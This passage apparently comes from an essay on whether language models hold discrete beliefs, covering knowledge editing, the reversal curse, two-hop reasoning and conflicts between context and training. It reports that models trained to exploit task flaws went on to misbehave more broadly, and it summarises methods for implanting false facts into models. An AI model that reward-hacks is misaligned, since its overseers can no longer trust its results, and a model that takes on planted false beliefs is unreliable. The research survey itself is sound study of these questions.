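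They can supply the fact as text in the context, edit selected weights, or train the model further on documents that state it, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose that the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates the world's post, moved its headquarters from Bern to Lisbon. (It hasn't.) These questions test what the model does with the news:

| Test | Question | Old answer | New answer |
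|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | Where does the Universal Postal Union have its headquarters? | Bern | Lisbon |
| Paraphrase | Which city is home to the Universal Postal Union's head office? | Bern | Lisbon |
| Reversal | Which UN agency has its headquarters in Lisbon? | none | Universal Postal Union |
| Two steps | Which river flows through the city where the Universal Postal Union has its headquarters? | Aare | Tagus |
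| Neighbour | Where does the World Health Organization have its headquarters? | Geneva | Geneva |

The neighbour question tests functional discreteness, because a fact about another agency should not change. The river question tests whether the model combines the new fact with what it had already learned about Lisbon.

### How an edit changes the weights

Knowledge editing tries to change one stored fact at a time, which Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to do in Network A. Locate-and-edit methods rely on evidence that a language model stores facts mostly in a few neighbouring layers, in the part of each layer that processes each token separately after attention has done its work. There a matrix of weights W multiplies one list of numbers, k, to give another, v. Editors treat k as a key that identifies the subject and v as a value that holds information about it. (These keys and values are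 different from the ones in the cache.)

To move the postal agency, the editor finds the key that the network computes for its name, and then a value that makes the model say "Lisbon". The remaining task is to find a new matrix Ŵ that turns this key into this value without disturbing other facts. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as:

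‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values for the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those the editor wants to keep.

In a made-up example with two numbers per key, the postal agency's key is (1, 0) and the World Health Organization's is (0.6, 0.8). Let d be the change needed in the postal agency's value. The editor can add the matrix duᵀ to W, where u is a list of two numbers and each entry of the matrix is a number in d times a number in u. The value for any key k then changes by d times the dot product of u and k. With u = (1, 0), the postal agency's value changes by d, but the health agency's also changes by 0.6d, which moves it part of the way towards Lisbon. With u = (1, −0.75), the postal agency's value still changes by d, while the health agency's changes by (0.6 − 0.6)d, which is zero.

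That second update can change every number in W and still leave the other fact exactly as it was, so shared weights don't by themselves prevent a discrete change. With two numbers per key, though, an update can protect only one other key. Real keys have thousands of numbers, but a large model stores far more facts than that, so an editor can't generally protect them all exactly.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) makes a change of this kind. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes two successors to ROME: MEMIT, which spreads edits over several early layers, and AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to a "null space" of changes that have no effect on protected keys. The change with u = (1, −0.75) is an example of such a change.

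### Edited facts and their consequences

Early tests of knowledge editing mostly checked whether the model gave the new answer. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) pointed out that changing one fact implies changes to others, and introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test for them. Prominent editing methods often failed to make these further changes.

*MQuAKE* (2023) used questions that chain several facts, like the one about the river. Edited models could recall the new facts but failed on questions whose answers followed from them. The paper also proposed MeLLo, which keeps the changed facts as text in an external memory instead of editing the weights. The model breaks a question into parts and checks its answer to each against the memory. For the river question, it might first answer "Bern", find the stored sentence about Lisbon, correct itself,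 and then ask which river flows through Lisbon. MeLLo did much better than the edited models, which were mostly versions of GPT-J and Vicuna. However, MeLLo also lets the model work in written steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from storing the facts as text.

Editing has improved since then, but the problem remains. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME at different depths in the network. After a late-layer edit, the network retrieved the new fact too late to use it in the next step, and the edit carried over less well to other questions. Edited models also tended to give the edited answer whatever the question was, such as "Lisbon" when asked for a river. Their "redundant editing" strategy improved accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, a 96% increase,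 which implies a rise from about 16% to about 32%.

### Reversals

The best-known failure of trained facts involves a simple reversal. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Their test, described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), used sentences about invented celebrities, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on these sentences, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

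Swapping the terms of a sentence is a fair test only if the original implies the reversed version. "Dogs are mammals", for example, doesn't imply that mammals are dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a valid reversal as one that uses the inverse relation, such as "is the parent of" for "is the child of".

The reversal curse also depends on how a network learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports 0% accuracy on one reversal task for Llama and about 80% for GLM, which has a different training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and found far better performance on reversals. So the failure doesn't follow merely from storing facts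 in distributed weights.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context window. They then tested it on statements that followed from the documents but did not appear in them. The documents were about invented people or used nonsense words, so the model could not rely on what it had learned earlier.

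In the test with Berglund's celebrities, the model had to pick the right name out of four, so guessing would score 25%. With the documents in context, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose names it had learned to produce as completions during training.

Text in context had a smaller advantage with nonsense comparisons, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. It had a large advantage with syllogisms, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did somewhat better than guessing on the syllogisms, perhaps because a few valid conclusions also follow familiar patterns of words.

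A larger test used a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects with nonsense names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Putting the documents in context still worked better overall than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts in the documents gave the model another way to reach the answer. For example, learning that eagles have wings gives it some evidence that they are birds, even if it doesn't reverse "birds include eagles". When the only fact the documents stated about a category was the larger category it belonged to, putting them in context barely helped.

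Their remedy was to have a model draw inferences from text and add these to the training data. In one version, it rephrased and reversed individual sentences. In another, it read the whole dataset and wrote out connections between one document and the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset often worked better than putting the original documents in context. With this method, the model could learn the postal agency's reversal, but only because a model had already inferred it from text and written it down.

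Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found the same weaknesses in the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding inferences to one dataset did not measurably improve performance on a second dataset that the model had also learned. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to recall relevant facts in writing before it answered. After this training, the model did nearly as well on syllogisms as it did with the documents in context, and it also improved on the second dataset.

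Performance on pure reversals also improved but remained well below the level reached with text in context. In one successful case, the model had to name the free-diver who had swum with the mythical Kraken. It went through the invented celebrities one by one, recalled what each had done, and rejected those that didn't match. It still went only from a name to a description, and the method works only if the right name comes up. For the postal agency, the equivalent would be to go through the UN agencies and recall where each one is.

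### Combining two facts without writing anything

A model that can write out its steps can split the river question into two easy ones. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, asked whether models could also combine facts when they had to answer immediately. They made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a town). For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each phrased in 30 ways.

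Four models, including GPT-4o, were tested on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. All four could recall the separate facts and did well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance.

One possible explanation is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. It processes its layers in sequence, so if it retrieves Hay in the twentieth layer, it can't then use a birthplace stored in the tenth. The researchers therefore trained the marriages into early layers and the birthplaces into later ones. They also tried a training signal that encouraged the network to represent Hay while processing the phrase about Russ's spouse. Neither change enabled the models to combine the facts.

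Models could combine two facts if both had appeared in the same training document. Llama 3 8B could also do so without any fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten other pairs. Its accuracy was well short of perfect, but better than with facts trained separately. Models also had some success when one fact was new and the other came from their original training. Llama 3 8B was trained on invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and recalled over 99% of them. It correctly answered about 65% of direct questions about the real things in those facts, such as the languages, but only about 20% of questions that required combining an invented fact with a real one.

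Balesni and colleagues suspect that training teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an answer, while the second step needs Hay in a form the network can use to look up another fact. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found good evidence for something similar in a setting closer to the postal example, where the model's earlier training already covered the intermediate item. A person might change citizenship to Japan, and the question would ask for the head of state of her country.

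After fine-tuning, models recalled 97–100% of the changed facts, but Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 30% of 213 two-step questions. Shi examined its activations in a late layer at the end of the phrase referring to the country, and found that they were closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of the questions tested. Shi then replaced these activations with those the original model had computed from a plain sentence about the new country. For models trained in several ways, this raised accuracy on one form of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. Using activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second step could work, but it had been getting the wrong input. In the postal case, the model might answer "Lisbon" when asked directly but still answer "the Aare" when asked for the river in "the city where the Universal Postal Union has its headquarters".

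Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the activations for that phrase to resemble those for the new item, and keeps them unchanged for a few "neighbours", which are facts of the same kind about other subjects. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, and its last two columns count only facts that the model knew beforehand.

| Method | Two-step questions right | Neighbours kept | Unrelated facts kept |
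|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE (adds practice in reasoning) | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

The model combined its original facts only about half the time, so a new fact that sometimes fails to combine is not unusual. The damage to neighbouring facts is a more serious problem for functional discreteness. Learning one person's new citizenship made the model lose more than half of its comparable facts about other people. Shi's training repeated the same few sentences 40 times. A gentler method might do less damage, but even LEGIBLE lost a third of the neighbouring facts.

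AlphaEdit did much better in this respect, preserving 93–99% of neighbouring and unrelated facts. The edited model also answered about half of the two-step questions, but accuracy was only 2–12% when it first had to work out the subject of the edit from a description. For example, an edit attached to the name "Universal Postal Union" would probably not help with a question about the headquarters of the agency that Heinrich von Stephan helped to found.

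Requiring an answer without written steps may be an unfair test of trained beliefs, since a person asked about the river would probably think of Lisbon before naming the Tagus. Failure therefore shouldn't be treated as proof that the model lacks the belief. But the restriction doesn't explain why the same kind of model does better under it when both facts are in its context.

### How deeply a model accepts a new fact

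Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared prompting, editing and document training on 24 false facts, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are hidden opening instructions, and kept the most effective one for each fact. For editing, they used AlphaEdit. For training, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a world in which the fact was true, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a masked tag at the start of each document, the trained model tended to bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

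They then gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both affected the results, but edited models often picked up only one aspect of the fact.

The researchers tested whether models would keep a fact when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while document-trained models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. One document-trained model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it, so if it believed the law, it did so only in some settings.

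This test of robustness partly measures stubbornness, because someone who learns that her only source was unreliable ought to reconsider. The model can see the one source of a prompted fact, but it has no record it can check for a trained fact.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. After either prompting or document training, the probes mostly classified the new fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The probes identified most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones learned from documents. The researchers note that a probe may detect odd features of the generated documents rather than disbelief.

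Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined training with facts in context. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag before it, and then put a new false fact in the tag in the prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief if it used the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The 9% understates how often the original model accepted the fact, because it often used the fact but said where it came from, and people also name their sources for things they believe.

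The combined method held up less well under challenge than training on documents about the one fact. But that narrower training weakened the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river. With the combined method, the model kept most of that ability.

A claim trained into a model's weights can also fail to affect what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on thousands of documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score, as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but when later training taught them to do it, they also began to behave badly in other ways. Prompts that presented reward hacking as acceptable during the later training prevented this wider misbehaviour, which the documents had not done.

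### The postal agency by each route

Based on these results, a model that can't write out its reasoning would probably answer questions about the postal agency roughly as follows. The studies used different models and questions, so the percentages are only a guide.

| Test | Sentence in context | AlphaEdit | Fine-tuning on a few paraphrases | Training on many documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon |
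| Paraphrase | Lisbon | Lisbon if it names the agency | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Reversal | usually the right agency | probably wrong | wrong | right if the documents also put Lisbon first |
| Two steps | often the Tagus | the Tagus about half the time | the Tagus about 30% of the time | probably the Tagus if the documents mention it |
| Neighbour | Geneva | almost always Geneva | often wrong | probably Geneva, with some risk of wider effects |

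The prediction for AlphaEdit's reversal is inferred from its failure when a question doesn't name the subject. The answers in the last column depend on what the documents cover. For example, a writer who describes the agency's new offices on the Tagus has already done the second step of the inference for the model.

### Where text loses its advantage

Models cannot always combine facts given in context. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and said who was born in the same year as whom. The models had to give the birth year of someone whose year they could find only through that link. Most models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

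*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that very small models, the size of GPT-2, can fail to reverse a fact even when it is in their context. Given "The son of Michael is John", they may have trouble completing "The father of John is". In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), changing a fact through the context worked well for direct questions but much less well for multi-step ones. Weight editing showed the same pattern, and the gap was larger in smaller models. *Context-CoT* (2026) still calls learning new information from context "a severe bottleneck".

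*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a mathematical analysis, distinguishes two reasons why training a model on documents might work better than putting them in its context. If the documents don't all fit in the context window, training can supply information the model would otherwise lack. If they do fit, the model already has all the information, so any advantage from training shows that it wasn't making full use of its context. By that reasoning, Lampinen's model probably missed conclusions it could have drawn from the documents in context, because it did better after training on added inferences than with those documents in context.

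### Keeping a fact and taking it back

The model can combine the sentence about Lisbon with other facts only while that sentence is in the context window. Once the conversation ends, the model will say "Bern" again. A trained fact remains, which fits Ramsey and colleagues' requirement that beliefs last, but Shi's results on neighbouring facts show that learning it can change other facts too. AlphaEdit comes closest to changing one lasting fact at a time, though the edited fact is tied to a name.

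A related difficulty arises if the postal agency cancels its move. If the fact is in context, deleting the sentence removes the support for both "Lisbon" and "Tagus" once the system has reprocessed the remaining text. If the model learned the move from thousands of documents, or from data with added inferences, it may have learned the new city and the new river separately. Training it to say "Bern" again might then leave it still answering "Tagus". These studies did not test this, but Shi found a similar inconsistency in models that stated a new fact and still reasoned from the old one.

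Adding inferences to the training data can therefore make a fact look better integrated than it is. A model that has learned the headquarters, the reversal and the river as separate answers has several pieces of information that happen to agree. We would ordinarily say that a person who knew about the move has one belief from which the rest follows. The results with LEGIBLE suggest that training can sometimes produce something closer to that single belief, since the model answered 71% of its two-step questions without any two-step training data.

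## When context contradicts training, and when stated text is accepted as true

Suppose the assistant program's notes on the butler now include the line "I came back on the morning train". The butler said this, and the program should keep the line without taking it as true. A sentence in the context window may also be a supposition, a line from a novel or a mistake. A system can therefore store a sentence without believing it. In a language model, the network determines which sentences are treated as true, and its weights may favour a different answer from the one in the text.

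### What separates a belief from a stored sentence

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish belief from other mental states by its standard of correctness, which is truth. Someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but if he believes he is, his belief is defective simply because it is false. By this standard, a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world, because those states serve to predict the training text and a false picture of the world could do that well. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth part of the states' purpose and so turn some of them into beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that such training may only connect a model to what its human raters think is true.

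The same distinction applies to text. If the sentence "The village hotel is closed for the season" is false, that is an error in Clouseau's notes but not in a novel. The difference is in how the system uses the sentence, so we need a way to tell whether a model takes it as true.

Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and computing:

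credence in p = A / (A + D)

A is the total probability of answers that assent, such as "yes" or "sure", and D is the total for answers that dissent. If a model assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise evades the question, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The formula is easy to apply to a sentence in context, but it measures only what the model will say. A model playing a character in a novel would assent to whatever the character believes, and Hofweber and colleagues note that the method fails for models that have learned to lie.

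Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network instead and set out four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means the representation mostly marks true statements as true on subjects where the model should be able to answer correctly, since true beliefs should help explain why the model does well. Coherence means it is logically consistent and stays the same when a statement is reworded. Uniformity means researchers can read it the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers. Use means the model relies on it when producing text.

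None of these criteria is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated statements were added. The probes had apparently learned something that only correlated with truth in the original statements. Coherence doesn't single out belief either, because "what most Westerners believe" may be as coherent as the truth. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since the direction in activations that separates true from false statements about cities seems to change when the statements are negated.

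Accuracy is hard to apply to a false sentence in the prompt, because a model that sensibly trusts a lying source will form a false belief. Researchers have to check a probe on settled facts and then apply it to the sentence in context, which assumes that the probe works the same way on both. Use is more informative here, because a model that accepts the line about the hotel should rely on it when judging the butler's story.

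### How often models follow the text

The usual experiment puts a false sentence before a question that the model could answer from training, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The answer shows whether the model followed the text ("London") or what it learned in training ("Warsaw").

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes two early results that seemed to conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored a document that contradicted their training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models followed such a document about 96% of the time. Longpre's team had swapped names in existing passages, leaving other details that still fitted the original name, while Xie's team had used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

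Later work supports this explanation. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. Every model then followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Some small models had never learned the facts in question, such as who wrote a given book, so their agreement with the text is weak evidence of how they weigh it against memory.

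The wording of the question could matter even more. After a false sentence about a capital, Qwen3-14B favoured the true capital 0% of the time when the prompt used the question-and-answer form above, 71% when it ended "The capital of Poland is", and 95% when it ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". "Of course" may suggest common knowledge, but the plainer ending doesn't include that cue. Fouilhé and colleagues left out the chat formatting that this model normally receives, which may have made it less stable.

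Jeripity Venkata tested commercial and open models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. In one condition, the model saw a false sentence before the question. In another, it first answered the question unaided, then saw the false sentence presented as a new source that disagreed with the model. Jeripity Venkata also ran a separate test with 100 questions, telling the model to use its own knowledge and warning it that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions, ranked by Wikipedia page views for their subjects.

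| Model | Sentence only: obscure | Sentence only: famous | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

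When given only the false sentence, four of the five models accepted it nearly every time. After first giving their own answer, all except Gemini resisted more, especially on famous facts. (DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect the quarter of its replies that gave neither answer.) But the model's first answer was by then also text in the context window, so the test did not simply compare text with memory. Memory still seems to have mattered, because resistance increased more for famous facts than for obscure ones even though the conversations had the same form.

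Plausibility also affects whether a model can ignore a passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge while a passage was in its context. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, for example by attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. With a plausible contradiction, accuracy fell to 33.7%. The plausible passages came from datasets in which both answers had real support, so following them broke the instruction but might have been a reasonable change of mind.

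*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied the influence of sources using invented people, places and organisations, so that training would not interfere. The study gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and named a source for each. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Naming two different users above a single table shifted the preference by only about 6 points, even though a second user, unlike a second copy, adds some evidence. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

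A model can come to accept a claim because it is repeated, which is a reason unrelated to the evidence for it. People also find repeated claims more believable, so this doesn't show that models lack beliefs.

### A direction that switches between context and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) searched for the part of a network that determines whether it answers from the context or from its training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on prompts containing a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. Each statement and question appeared with both instructions, so only the instruction could explain a difference between the two answers.

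They then transplanted only the attention outputs at the last token from one version's run into the other's. Transplants in layers 12 to 16 were enough to switch the answer from "London" to "Paris" or back. Layer 24 was crucial for supplying either answer. This suggests that the network selects which source to use by layer 16 and retrieves the answer later.

The next step was to look for a single direction in layer 16's activations that carried the choice. A direction is a list of numbers u, scaled to have length 1, and the dot product u·h measures how far the activations h extend along it. Minder and colleagues trained u so that replacing this one measurement with its value from the other run would produce the other run's answer. They tested the result by removing the instruction from the prompt and setting the measurement to a chosen number c:

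h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

With c = 6 the model should answer "London", and with c = −6 it should answer "Paris". In a made-up example with two numbers, if h is (3, 5) and u is (1, 0), setting c to −6 gives (−6, 5). The second number stays the same because the second number in u is 0.

Success required the right answer at both settings for the same statement and question. The fine-tuned model succeeded 83% of the time using the direction, compared with 95% using written instructions. The same direction also worked 73% of the time in the ordinary chat version of Llama, where it did much better than written instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models.

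This is good evidence that the choice of source is partly separate from the content of the answers. But the setting applies to a whole answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can mark one sentence in its context as true and the next as false. The direction also comes from prompts about which source to use, and a model that answers "London" under instruction doesn't necessarily believe London is the capital of France. The method also worked less well when the model had to reason from the text than when it could copy the answer. One such reasoning task was to work out (5 + 1)/2 after reading that 5 + 1 = 8.

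### Fiction, quotation and supposition

Readers often have to use a sentence without accepting it. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a model should stick to the text of a newspaper opinion article when a user asks for its main argument, but draw on its other knowledge when the user asks for criticisms. Newer models can do something like this. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer when told to use only the document, and rarely gave it when told to use its own knowledge. The experiments with drinks in containers showed that models can also distinguish a character's belief from the facts of a story.

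Small models may not even register a negation. Fouilhé and colleagues changed "is" to "is not" in sentences like "The capital of Poland is London". This barely changed how often Pythia-160M preferred the false capital to the true one, but it lowered the rate by 42 percentage points in the 12-billion-parameter version. The smallest model seems to have responded to the name "London" and largely missed the "not".

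Role play gives a more puzzling result. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined directions in a model's activations that separate factual from non-factual answers, while replaying prewritten conversations to the model. In one conversation, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Factual answers to general questions stayed roughly where they had been along these directions, but for questions related to the conversation, the factual and non-factual answers swapped sides.

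The role play therefore did not spread to ordinary facts, as one would expect of pretence. But on the role play's own subject, these directions no longer distinguished what was true from what was true only in the role play. The model may have come to accept what its character said, or the directions may track which answer is right for the current conversation, which can differ from the truth during role play. The second possibility also makes it harder to interpret the earlier finding that probes classified false facts from a persuasive prompt as true, because the model might have believed those facts or merely given the answers that fit the prompt.

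Suppositions are hard to detect for a similar reason. Someone who supposes that the hotel was open will draw the same conclusions as someone who believes it, but she drops the supposition afterwards and doesn't act on it. A tester could ask a language model to suppose that the hotel was open, let it work out where the butler slept, and then ask which part of his story the police should check. If the model left out the hotel on the grounds that it was open, the supposition would have turned into something more like a belief.

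### Whether acceptance can leave beliefs discrete

These results suggest an objection to the idea that text supplies discrete beliefs. The sentences are separate, but whether the network accepts each one can depend on how fluent the passage is, how well known the fact is, who said it, how many copies appear and how the question is worded. The network processes all these factors with the same entangled weights it uses for everything else. If a sentence becomes a belief only through that process, adding text to a network does not by itself restore propositional modularity.

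But every believer needs some process for accepting or rejecting claims. Clouseau rejects the butler's story, perhaps partly because of something in the butler's manner that he could not put into words. His belief that the hotel is closed can still be separate from his other beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues' requirements apply to the beliefs a person has, so the process that formed them need not have discrete parts. A learned, distributed judgement about what to accept is therefore compatible with propositional modularity.

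This reply seems right, but it works only if acceptance has a stable result. Once Clouseau has accepted that the hotel is closed, he relies on this however people phrase their questions. Qwen3-14B's swing from 0% to 95% looks more like a new decision for each prompt. A change in response to an instruction is less troubling, because people also answer differently when asked what a document says than when asked what is true. Claude and GPT-5.5 may have reached stable verdicts on the false sentences they followed, but Jeripity Venkata did not test this by varying the wording of the questions.

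The model also has to judge each claim separately. If there are ten lines about the butler and the model rejects his claim about the train, it should still accept the other nine. Schuster and colleagues showed that models can favour one part of the context over another, but their two tables differed in only one detail, so they couldn't test whether distrust of one detail spreads to the rest. A better test would discredit a single line and then ask about all ten, wording each question in several ways.

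A system can also write down some of its verdicts. The program could replace the butler's words with "The butler claims that he came back on the morning train", which the system can accept as true while rejecting the claim itself. Anyone could then read, correct or delete that verdict like any other note. The network would still have to understand that "claims" leaves open whether the rest of the sentence is true, and Pythia-160M's trouble with "not" shows that a model can fail to account for a word like that.

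## Retrieval and external memory as hybrids of symbolic storage and neural processing

A system can store a sentence like "The butler claims that he came back on the morning train" outside its neural network and retrieve it when a question requires it. Engineers have built many such memories, storing anything from lists of numbers to whole sentences. If the stored items are symbols and a neural network reads them, the system may partly have the classical architecture that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended against neural networks in 1988.

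In a classical architecture, symbols have constituent structure. "Jerry loves Paul" contains symbols for Jerry, Paul and loving, and the same symbols can be rearranged to make "Paul loves Jerry". The processes that work on the symbols also respond to that structure. A program that infers P from "P and Q" does so whether the sentences are about hotels or trains. A filing cabinet full of sentences has the structured symbols but none of the processes. So an external memory can make a system's storage classical without making its processing classical.

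### Stored vectors and stored examples

Memory networks and the Neural Turing Machine, both from 2014, gave a neural network a separate memory of vectors, or lists of numbers. The Neural Turing Machine and its 2016 successor, the differentiable neural computer, read this memory softly, by taking a weighted sum of all the slots, as attention does with saved values. If two slots contain (10, 0) and (0, 10) and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the network reads (8, 2), which is in neither slot. Soft reading lets backpropagation train the whole system, because a small change in the weights makes a small change in the result. But the network also determines what to write in the slots, so people can't usually read a slot as a proposition. Neither the storage nor the processing in these systems is classical. Their memories mostly served as working memory during a computation.

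Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, stored examples instead. They ran a trained language model once over a collection of text. For every word, they saved the activations computed from the words before it, paired with the word itself. To predict a new word, their system finds the saved activations closest to the current ones and gives each neighbour a share proportional to exp(−d), where d is its distance. Adding up the shares for each word gives p_kNN, which the system mixes with the language model's own prediction:

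p(y|x) = λp_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ)p_LM(y|x)

x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, and λ sets how much the neighbours count. In a made-up example, the text is "The Universal Postal Union has its headquarters in". The search returns two contexts followed by "Bern", at distances 1 and 2, and one followed by "Geneva", at distance 2. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so "Bern" gets (0.368 + 0.135)/0.638, or 0.79.

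| Prediction | Bern | Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Neighbours alone | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Mixed, λ = 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Mixed, λ = 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Mixed, λ = 0.65, closest entry deleted | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The last row applies if no other entry takes the deleted one's place. The value 0.25 worked best on text like the model's training data, and 0.65 worked best on a new kind of text. On Wikipedia articles, the neighbours lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better. The neighbours helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

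Anyone can delete a single entry from this memory, but an entry records only that "Bern" followed a certain context. One sentence about the postal agency produces an entry for each of its words, and other sentences stating the same fact produce more. Comparing contexts also depends on the neural network. When Khandelwal and colleagues instead mixed in a model that matches exact word sequences, perplexity improved by only 0.2.

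### Passages placed in the context

Retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores ordinary text. A search gives each passage z a probability of being the right one for question x, and the language model computes the probability of an answer y with that passage in its context window. The system then adds up the results:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x)p(y|x, z)

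Suppose someone asks whether the butler could have slept at the village hotel. The search assigns a weight of 0.7 to a note that the hotel is closed and 0.3 to an old brochure advertising its rooms. If the model answers "no" with probability 0.9 after reading the note and 0.2 after reading the brochure, its overall probability of answering "no" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If someone deletes the note, only the brochure remains and the probability falls to 0.2.

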